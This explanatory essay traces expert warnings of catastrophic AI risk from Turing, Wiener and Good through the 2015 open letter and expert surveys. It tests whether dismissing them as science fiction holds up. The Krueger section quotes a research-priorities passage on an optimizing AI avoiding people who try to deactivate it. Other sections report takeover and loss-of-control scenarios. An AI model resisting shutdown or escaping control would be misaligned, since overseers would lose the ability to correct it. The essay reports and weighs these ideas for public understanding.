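# Have credible experts warned of catastrophic AI risk? The "science fiction" dismissal tested against the record

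## What the dismissal claims and how to test it

Since the early years of electronic computing, some scientists have warned that machines more capable than people could do enormous harm. The warnings are now about artificial intelligence (AI), and the gravest are of human extinction. A common reply is that these fears are science fiction, often with the suggestion that AI researchers do not share them. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely debate the odds of extinction.

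"That's science fiction" can express three claims. It can mean that no credible expert has warned of catastrophic AI risk, that experts have said something but less than the newspapers report, or that experts did give the warning, sincerely, and are wrong.

Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, published while the computer scientist Yann LeCun directed AI research at Facebook, comes close to claiming that no credible expert is worried. It traced the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to assumptions "drawn more from science fiction than the real world", and added that few people who work in AI worried much about runaway superintelligence. In the New Scientist essay *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a researcher with ten years in AI later described this attitude among colleagues, saying they had been too quick to treat outsiders as ignorant and were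 often themselves ignorant of the arguments.

Complaints of exaggeration are usually about verbs and numbers. A scientist says that AI "could" cause a disaster, and a headline writer changes "could" to "will". People also change survey results when they repeat them, as they have with the surveys by the research group AI Impacts, the source of an often-repeated figure about extinction.

People who think the experts are wrong about extinction often concede that the fear is sincere or that leading experts have voiced it. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that staff at some AI companies really do fear extinction, but he calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd. Two Montreal AI researchers, Lajoie and Sridhar, called the extinction story a "well-known Hollywood plotline" in 2023 while granting that some of the field's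 top experts had signed a warning about it. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at 0% (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*).

Letters, transcripts, signature lists and survey data can show whether experts gave a warning and whether anyone has exaggerated it. The cases that follow address only those two questions. Whether the warning is correct depends on arguments about machines that mostly do not exist yet, and documents cannot settle those arguments.

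The two camps disagree about who counts as a credible expert. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that the company researchers who raised the alarm that September acted in good faith, but disputes that their jobs make them authorities. He also doubts the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, because Hinton's views on AI and consciousness dismay cognitive scientists. From the opposite camp, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists "Wrong Experts" among the sources of doubt, meaning AI researchers who know their own specialty but have never studied safety. If each camp may disqualify the other's experts after hearing them, the claim that no credible expert has warned of catastrophe can never be proved false, so the criteria for credibility have to be set before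 any experts are named.

### The terms in the warnings

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of societies, up to and including extinction. Existential risk is the chance of extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, uses "catastrophic" more narrowly. It defines a catastrophe as an event that affects about 10% of the world's people, some 800 million today, but from which humanity can recover, unlike an existential disaster. The people affected need not die, as the chapter's examples range from the Black Death to unemployment bad enough to destabilise whole economies. A scientist who warns of catastrophe in this sense has therefore not predicted extinction.

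Superintelligence means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Both terms come up mostly in warnings about loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI, for example by using it to build a biological weapon. Warnings about misuse don't involve machines rebelling, so a reply about robot uprisings doesn't address them.

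"Loss of control" causes the most trouble of these terms. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by many governments, class it as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes their strict definition, in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that much of the literature never defines control, which they propose to define as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their definition, people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and the potential for this has existed for a long time. Two experts can therefore both warn of "loss of control" when one means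 a global disaster and the other means something much milder.

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates also vary widely. Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton, whose own figure was between 10% and 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". A p(doom) is good evidence that the person giving it takes the danger seriously, but poor evidence of how large the danger is. Nobody can compare it with another person's estimate without a definition of doom and a date.

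### Who counts as an AI expert

Newspapers use the phrase "AI experts" for people who know quite different things. Machine-learning researchers develop and study methods for computers to learn from data. Safety researchers study how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Executives of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, see unreleased systems and internal plans, but some have never done research. Social scientists of AI study how the technology affects work, politics and institutions. Forecasters estimate the odds of future events. The best, known as superforecasters, have a proven record in forecasting tournaments but usually no special knowledge of AI.

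One person can belong to several of these groups, and a large assessment can draw on most of them. For their assessment, Bengio and colleagues had senior advisers including the machine-learning pioneer Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, and they also used work by the Forecasting Research Institute.

Views on whether AI risk is overstated depend on which experts are asked. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in AI, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.57 to the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. The groups also differed in how familiar they were with the arguments. About 63% of all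 respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, which conflicts with the 37% who knew at least a little.) The safety researchers knew less about some standard machine-learning methods.

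These numbers are weak. Only about 10% of the people Field wrote to replied, and their views may differ from those of the people who didn't (non-response bias). At most ten or so were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme, to which Field also belonged. The gap between the safety researchers and everyone else is wide enough to take seriously as a pattern, but the averages could easily shift in a larger sample.

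No group of experts covers the whole subject. A forecast of extinction needs claims about what machines will be able to do, what they will aim at and how well human societies could resist, and a leading authority on one of these may be an amateur on the others. Yampolskiy compares this to building, where an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits. Marcus applies the same point to the company researchers. He accepts that a former employee can testify to what colleagues believe, but sees little reason to credit those colleagues with broad knowledge of the world outside their technical field, and the scenarios in which machines defeat humanity depend on such knowledge, including knowledge of war.

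### How a layperson can judge between experts

Readers who cannot assess the technical arguments still have to decide whom to believe. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how they could choose with good reason. His "novice" faces two experts who contradict each other, and has no opinions on the subject firm enough to decide between them. Goldman examined five kinds of evidence that the novice might use.

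Many premises in the experts' arguments are "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot check them. But a novice can sometimes see that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign of greater expertise, and warns that polish and quick replies can give the same impression.

His second kind of evidence is agreement among other experts. Appraisal by others, such as degrees, positions and professional ratings, is closely related. An institution that certifies someone largely vouches that the person has mastered the methods and accepts the facts that the institution considers fundamental.

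Another test is whether experts have interests or biases that could distort their judgement. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who found that 38% of published studies of new cancer drugs with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, it is harder to tell which way financial interests bias experts. Yampolskiy argues that researchers whose careers and stock options depend on AI have a motive to play down the danger. Ball suspects that alarm can help sell AI, since a product that might end civilisation must be powerful. Marcus adds that campaigners who warn of doom have attracted enormous funding. Knowing that someone has a stake is useful, but does not by itself show which way to correct for it.

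Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best guide for judging experts. In 2000, very few people could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see who was right. Nobody could confirm an extinction warning this way, because no one would survive to do so. Predictions of what AI will be able to do by a certain year can be checked, and an expert's record on those is relevant, but only to part of the argument.

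Goldman's caution about agreement matters a great deal for open letters. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, just as a rumour gains nothing when a fourth person repeats it. He supports this with probability theory. Let H be some claim, and let X and Y be two experts who believe it. How far their agreement should move a novice depends on how much likelier the agreement is if H is true than if H is false:

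P(X and Y believe H | H true) / P(X and Y believe H | H false) = [P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

The last bracket is the evidence Y adds. If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is mistaken as when X is right, that bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. Suppose a reader gives H a 10% chance, and X is twice as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. Learning that X believes H raises the reader's estimate to about 18%. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same view separately would raise it to about 31%, while one who copied X would leave it at 18%.

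Someone who hears X's reasons, looks for flaws that X overlooked, and agrees after finding none adds evidence, even without being completely independent of X. For the same reason, a small group of careful, separate thinkers can outweigh a large one, and Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists. The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind the guru example is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, signatures on a letter are stronger evidence when the signers have examined the question for themselves, and counting the names does not show whether they have.

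### Five questions for each warning

Goldman wanted to know which expert to believe. Whether experts have given a warning at all is a narrower question, but checking it has to start at an earlier step, because most people encounter these warnings second-hand, through a news story or a social media post. The check consists of five questions.

1. Is there a primary text? A letter, paper, recording or survey report counts, and somebody's summary of one does not.
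2. Is the speaker's identity confirmed? Famous names attract false quotations, and online petitions can attract false signatures.
3. What exactly does the speaker assert? "AI could cause extinction" states a possibility. "There is a 10% chance by 2040" states a probability. "Governments should treat this as seriously as pandemics" sets a priority, and "governments should ban it" recommends a policy.
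4. Is the person's expertise relevant, and do they have a stake? Appraisal by others and track record belong here, along with money and reputation.
5. How much of the field agrees? This calls for a survey or something like it, with a known method, and for some idea of whether the people who agree reached their views separately.

Asking what a speaker asserts catches many errors, because people can accept one kind of statement and reject another. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have agreed with both. The two answers are consistent, because a danger can deserve attention and still be smaller than the people who warn most loudly about it suppose.

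These questions can be applied to an invented headline, "400 top scientists say AI will wipe us out by 2036". Suppose the story rests on a real open letter, which says that advanced AI "could" threaten human survival and that governments should fund research on the problem. The words "will" and "2036" come instead from an interview with one signer, who runs a company that sells AI safety software and so has a financial interest in the warning. The organisers have confirmed 380 of the 400 signatures, but not that of the most famous person named in the story. Of the confirmed signers, 150 publish research on machine learning or AI safety, and the rest are mostly physicists and entrepreneurs. The letter cannot show how much of the field agrees, since nobody knows how many researchers saw it and declined to sign. The headline is wrong to attribute one signer's dated prediction to all 400, but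 it would also be wrong to reply that "no serious scientist believes that AI could threaten our survival", because 150 relevant researchers signed a letter saying that it could.

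## Turing, Wiener and Good: warnings from the founders of computing, 1951 to 1965

Between 1951 and 1965, three founders of computing and its neighbouring fields, Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, warned of AI risk and gave their reasons. Calling that risk science fiction suggests that the worry began in novels and films, and fiction writers did raise it before computer scientists. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of computer stories, finds machines turning on their makers as early as *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, Butler had already predicted in the 1860s that machines would come to rule people.

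### Turing's radio talk

Turing gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) as a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester in which a guest gave a talk and a panel then discussed it. The regular panellists included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

Turing described how machines might learn and improve. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could talk to one another to sharpen their wits. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control "at some stage", and pointed to Butler's *Erewhon*, where the same idea appears.

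Turing's warning is brief and concerns loss of control. He gave no date beyond "at some stage" and no probability of a takeover, and he did not predict that the machines would kill anyone. He also did not explain why machines that think better than people should end up in charge.

In another warning from 1951, quoted in Wilks's (2019) *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing imagined that people might keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He called the danger something that "can give us anxiety", but he did not predict human extinction in these remarks.

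### Wiener's argument and Samuel's reply

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He gave a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, and the journal *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener warned that a fast machine with a badly chosen purpose could be dangerous even if it was no cleverer than people, whereas Turing's warning had assumed a machine that was.

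People can only stop a machine in time if they notice that something is going wrong. A machine that works much faster than they do may finish before they can intervene, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver reacts. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because they send him no information about his position. An operator with a working off switch likewise needs information to know when to press it.

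Learning makes the problem worse. Wiener's example was a checkers (draughts) program at IBM. It reviewed past games and changed how much weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener thought that designers of such machines would lose track of many of the steps by which the machines reached their conclusions.

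Wiener then asked what happens if the purpose is wrong. A bottle factory told to maximise production might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener also thought learning machines might one day decide when to launch a nuclear attack. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's scoring differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. Wiener argued that before starting a machine they could not interrupt, people had to be sure they had given it the purpose they really desired, and not "a colorful imitation of it". The computer scientist Stuart Russell later took up this argument.

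Wiener believed that the catastrophe Butler had foreseen was coming nearer as machines became more capable, but he gave no odds or date for it. He would not predict when a computer would play master-level chess, though friends in the field told him 10 to 25 years. He expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level for a long time.

Wiener's other writings can give a different impression. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him as saying that the danger comes from "what man makes of" the machine, not from the machine itself. That is closer to a warning about misuse. Yet Wiener also drafted an article for *The New York Times* in 1949, which the paper turned down. In it, as quoted by Pessimists Archive, he was already predicting that machines would do what people asked for, not what they should have asked for. He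 worried about both dangers, so the quotation about misuse is not evidence that he dismissed the other.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, whom the checkers program had beaten, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, except when it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer has laid down. Samuel held that anyone who thought otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

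Wiener had begun his article by rejecting this saying. The two men could have agreed that a program contains only what people put into it and what follows from that, but they disagreed about whether this makes the machine safe. Samuel's point is an argument against a machine having hostile desires of its own, and Wiener had invited that reading by comparing machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters. But Wiener's bottle factory has no desires and ruins its owner by carrying out his instructions. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" could be harmful in the same way, since a programmer can write every rule and still fail to foresee the results.

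Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981, in comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, he wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. IBM had an obvious interest in calming the public in 1960, when a newspaper reported in a headline, reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, that IBM experts saw no threat from "electronic brains". But Samuel still held that opinion in 1981, when he was writing from Stanford University. So a leading expert also rejected the warning from the beginning, apparently with complete sincerity.

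### Good's intelligence explosion

Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. Most of his famous paper is about how brains store meaning and how a machine might do the same. The passage that people remember takes up a few lines near the start. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

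1. Let an ultraintelligent machine be one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

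The third step follows from the first two, if such a machine is possible at all. The fourth also assumes that each improvement does not make the next one too much harder. If every gain took ten times as much work as the one before, the machines would still surpass people, but progress could become very slow. Good offered no calculation to rule this out. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he considered whether machine intelligence might have a limit and thought it "odds on" that it did not. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could probably build the first ultraintelligent one for about twice the money.

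Good's warning is the condition that the machine be docile. He did not say how to make it docile, how likely it was to be so, or what would happen if it were not. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine," so he was not urging anyone to stop. Discussions of AI rarely leave out the explosion passage, as Gizmodo points out. A reader who knows only that passage could easily mistake Good for an opponent of the technology.

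Good was both hopeful and uneasy about ultraintelligent machines. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and Good suggested valuing such a machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value might be negative. He thought the machine could give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or could make the human race redundant. In the 1962 essay, he wanted the world to end up with only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

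Good gave a forecast for the machine, though not for disaster. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build it before the end of the century. He was wrong both times. He did better on the design. He expected a very large artificial neural network that learned through positive and negative reinforcement and handled language with ease, which is a fair outline of the AI systems of the 2020s, although he also thought its artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters. His failed dates are a reason to distrust his timing, but they do not refute his argument about what would follow if someone built the machine.

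### How much the three warnings prove

More than half a century before the open letters of the 2020s, leading scientists warned in print or on the air that people might lose control of intelligent machines. The claim that no serious expert has ever raised this possibility is therefore false.

These warnings are much weaker evidence about what other scientists thought, and they suggest that the three men were in a minority. Good recalled that when Turing was writing about thinking machines, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. He found it curious that people so seldom discussed the intelligence explosion outside science fiction. He gave the example of B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Wiener complained that many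 people had "pooh-poohed" the dangers. These are only the impressions of men who disagreed with the majority, but they don't support the idea that early computer scientists as a group were afraid of what they were building.

The three warnings should not count as three separate discoveries either, for the reason Goldman gave in his example of the guru and his followers. Good knew Turing and cited his work on thinking machines, and both Turing and Wiener had read Butler. Wiener's agreement adds more than Good's because his argument was different. Turing and Good worried about machines that surpass people, whereas Wiener's bottle factory would be dangerous even if it were unintelligent.

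### Fiction and science

All three acknowledged the connection with fiction. Turing cited Butler's *Erewhon*. Wiener also cited Butler, and drew on the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie of the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Good wrote that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." In *Will the computer outwit man?*, the journalist Burck (1964) linked the fear of computers to Frankenstein's monster and the androids of the science-fiction magazines. Science also influenced fiction. Stanley Kubrick, the director of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, consulted Good, and the film's murderous computer, HAL 9000, reached cinemas in 1968, after all these warnings.

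But the scientists did more than retell the stories. In the typical plot, machines become conscious and turn on their makers. Wiener's argument requires neither consciousness nor rebellion. He chose tales about magic that grants wishes too literally because they illustrated a fault he expected in real machines. Good answered an objection raised by one story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

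Rejecting a claim because of its origin, without examining the reasons for it, is known as the genetic fallacy. H. G. Wells wrote a novel about a time machine in 1895 and one about atomic bombs in 1914. Only the bombs now exist, and readers could not have predicted that from the fact that Wells had imagined both. An idea's appearance in fiction is not evidence for or against it. Someone who fears AI only because of a film has a poor reason, but the fear might still be justified on other grounds. Likewise, Good's advice to take science fiction seriously is an invitation to examine its ideas without assuming they are true.

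Taddeo and Floridi (2018), writing in *Science*, trace the ethical debate on AI to the 1960s and cite both Wiener's article and Samuel's reply. They also give the debate about the "singularity", a later name for a runaway growth of machine intelligence like the one Good described, as an example of "science fiction at best or an irresponsible distraction at worst". These positions are consistent, because Wiener's article doesn't describe an intelligence explosion, and one can accept his argument while rejecting Good's. They argue that the singularity debate starts from a wrong definition of AI, which is an objection to the idea itself and doesn't depend on its resemblance to fiction.

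## The dispute of 2014 to 2016 over whether AI researchers were worried

Turing, Wiener and Good spoke only for themselves. In 2008 a group of leading AI researchers set out to form a collective opinion on the long-term future of their field, and their overall view was sceptical.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened the group, with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University as chairs. The group met in February 2009 after months of discussion by email and phone. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both spoke out against warnings of AI catastrophe a few years later.

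Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. They linked such ideas to the general public, futurists and science-fiction writers, although the intelligence explosion was Good's idea. The panel wanted to tell outsiders why scientists felt comfortable, but the chairs' interim report doesn't give the reasons. It comes closest when it remarks that AI scientists themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

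The panel's members nevertheless agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. The panel also urged vigilance about misuse, such as malicious software that learns about its victims.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen the warnings as too alarmist and as coming from outside AI. Five years on, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, though he did not say how many. He attributed the change mainly to computers starting to see and hear after more than 50 years, which made many older planning and reasoning techniques far more useful.

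### The public warnings of 2014

In May 2014, while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, the British newspaper *The Independent* published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article by four scientists, Stephen Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek. The headline named only Hawking, the most famous of them. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction" would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake in history". They argued that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. Machines with superhuman intelligence could improve their own design, as Good had reasoned, and might out-manipulate human leaders or develop weapons that people cannot understand. In the long term, they wrote, the effect of AI would depend on "whether it can be controlled at all".

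The four writers gave no date or probability. They complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. Max Tegmark had co-founded one of those institutes, the Future of Life Institute, so he had a stake in that claim.

Only one of them, Stuart Russell, worked on AI. He was a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Hawking, Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, were physicists. They could speak with authority on whether physics rules out such machines, but had no special knowledge of how soon anyone might build one.

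The Oxford University philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* later that year. He argued that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity and that people should start working on the problem well in advance. The entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "we are summoning the demon". The headline of Live Science's *Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'* (2014) is firmer than his own words, which began with "If I were to guess" and ended with "it's probably that". Musk had also invested in Vicarious, a company that planned to build an artificial brain, and said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology.

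Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". According to Scientific American, he, Musk and Bill Gates were all responding to an initiative by Tegmark. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be. Critics could fairly say that most of the famous people warning about AI in 2014 were not AI researchers, though Russell was.

### The open letter of January 2015

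The Future of Life Institute then gathered signatures from inside the field for an open letter, which it released on 11 January 2015. Galef (2015) confirms this date in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, although the institute's page for the letter now shows one in October. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, put the first group of signers at over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers in its notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The total later passed 11,000.

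The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is mild. It does not mention extinction or superintelligence, and its strongest word for the danger is "pitfalls". The signers expected AI to have a growing effect on society and hoped that it might help eradicate disease and poverty. They recommended more research to make it robust and beneficial, writing, "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

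A longer document on research priorities accompanied the letter and was darker in places. David Krueger, then a student in Montreal, quotes a passage from it in *Diary of a doomer*, his memoir of arguing about AI risk. According to the passage, a system choosing the best actions for a task may have reason to avoid anything that stops it from continuing, including people who want to deactivate it. Krueger suspected at the time that the document was deliberately written not to sound urgent, to win wider support.

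The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known figures in deep learning, the method behind most of the field's recent progress. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, signed, and so did Peter Norvig of Google and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. At least eight members of the sceptical panel of 2009 also signed, including both chairs and Etzioni.

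These names are good evidence that leading researchers considered the control of AI a proper subject for research, but not that they feared a catastrophe. LeCun signed, and so did Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who years later rejected fears of an AI doomsday. Anyone who cites the letter as a warning from thousands of experts about extinction misrepresents it.

Supporters of the warnings also drew up lists of names. The Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered the suggestion that no AI researchers were concerned by listing prominent ones who had made strong statements about a near-term singularity "and/or" extreme risk from superintelligence. A researcher could hold either belief without the other, for example by expecting superintelligence soon and welcoming it.

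### Ng's comparison with Mars

Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he answered the warnings by comparing efforts to prevent AI from turning evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He explained that overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, when people may have settled the planet, but that nobody can work on it productively today.

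Ng thought human-level AI was remote for technical reasons. Translation programs had processed far more paired English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people. He inferred that humans learn in a very different way and that matching them would take "significantly different algorithms". He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he worried more that machines would displace workers.

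Ng's comparison was therefore about timing and priorities. He kept repeating it, and *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports a shorter version from a conference: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng went further in a Quora answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* He saw no realistic path to AI threatening humanity, and thought the fear was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom".

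Ng's comparison works only if the danger is very distant or can be prevented quickly. Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes 30 years of research. Ng is right to wait if the machines are 300 years away, but if they are 25 years away, researchers should have started five years ago. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) makes this argument. It puts human-level AI later than AI scientists usually did, but still argues that research should begin, because the work would take several decades. It also describes the worry as human extinction as a side effect of what the machines do, rather than machines waking up and turning on people, so Ng's talk of software turning "evil" does not answer it.

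### Krueger's account of the dismissals

Ng had given reasons, but Krueger found that most of his colleagues had given the question little thought. Krueger had gone into AI largely because he feared human extinction, and in 2013 he joined the University of Montreal, then a leading centre for deep learning, where Bengio became one of his supervisors. He expected to find that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or "hadn't really thought about it". A few were indeed looking forward to it. He recalls Bengio attributing the reported concerns to people who "read too much science fiction".

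In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger attributes this attitude to the field's history. AI had been through several cycles of hype and disappointment. By 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence and had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the question again in popular articles about killer machines, these researchers treated it as fiction.

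The second part of *Diary of a doomer* adds two more causes. Deep learning had been unfashionable and was only just starting to work, and its leaders did not much want to hear that success might be dangerous. Researchers also discounted the people giving the warning. They dismissed Bostrom's arguments as "philosophy", and in Krueger's circle they dismissed Russell, co-author of the main AI textbook, as a "good old-fashioned AI" man, meaning someone attached to methods older than machine learning.

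Krueger is partisan and is recalling some of these conversations from memory, but he reproduces an email he sent to his research group about the 2015 letter, which drew 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. His account fits Montreal better than the whole field, because the AAAI panel had spent months on the subject and reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. He also says that attitudes softened, and that Bengio soon came to see the concern as valid and worth a few people's time, though less pressing than other problems. By 2016, he says, other researchers listened politely when he told them he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and then told him about their own work.

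### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Memories of one laboratory cannot show what a whole field believed, but polls had covered the danger decades before this dispute. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming".

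Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, quote that result and report their own survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. Assuming that it would exist at some point, they also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

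| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of "on balance bad" | Average probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
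| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom's summary figure, a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, is an average of the probabilities experts gave. It is easy to misread as the share of experts who expected such an outcome. Very different opinions can produce the same average. The 21% among the most cited authors could come from 29 people who each said 21%, or from six who were certain of a bad outcome and 23 who saw no chance of one.

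The 31% also depends on who answered. More than two thirds of the responses came from the philosophy and general-intelligence conferences, which Müller or both men had organised or hosted, and respondents there put the probability of a bad outcome at about 35%. The two groups made up mainly of technical AI researchers put it at about 20%, which still indicates substantial concern, although they considered a good outcome about three times as likely.

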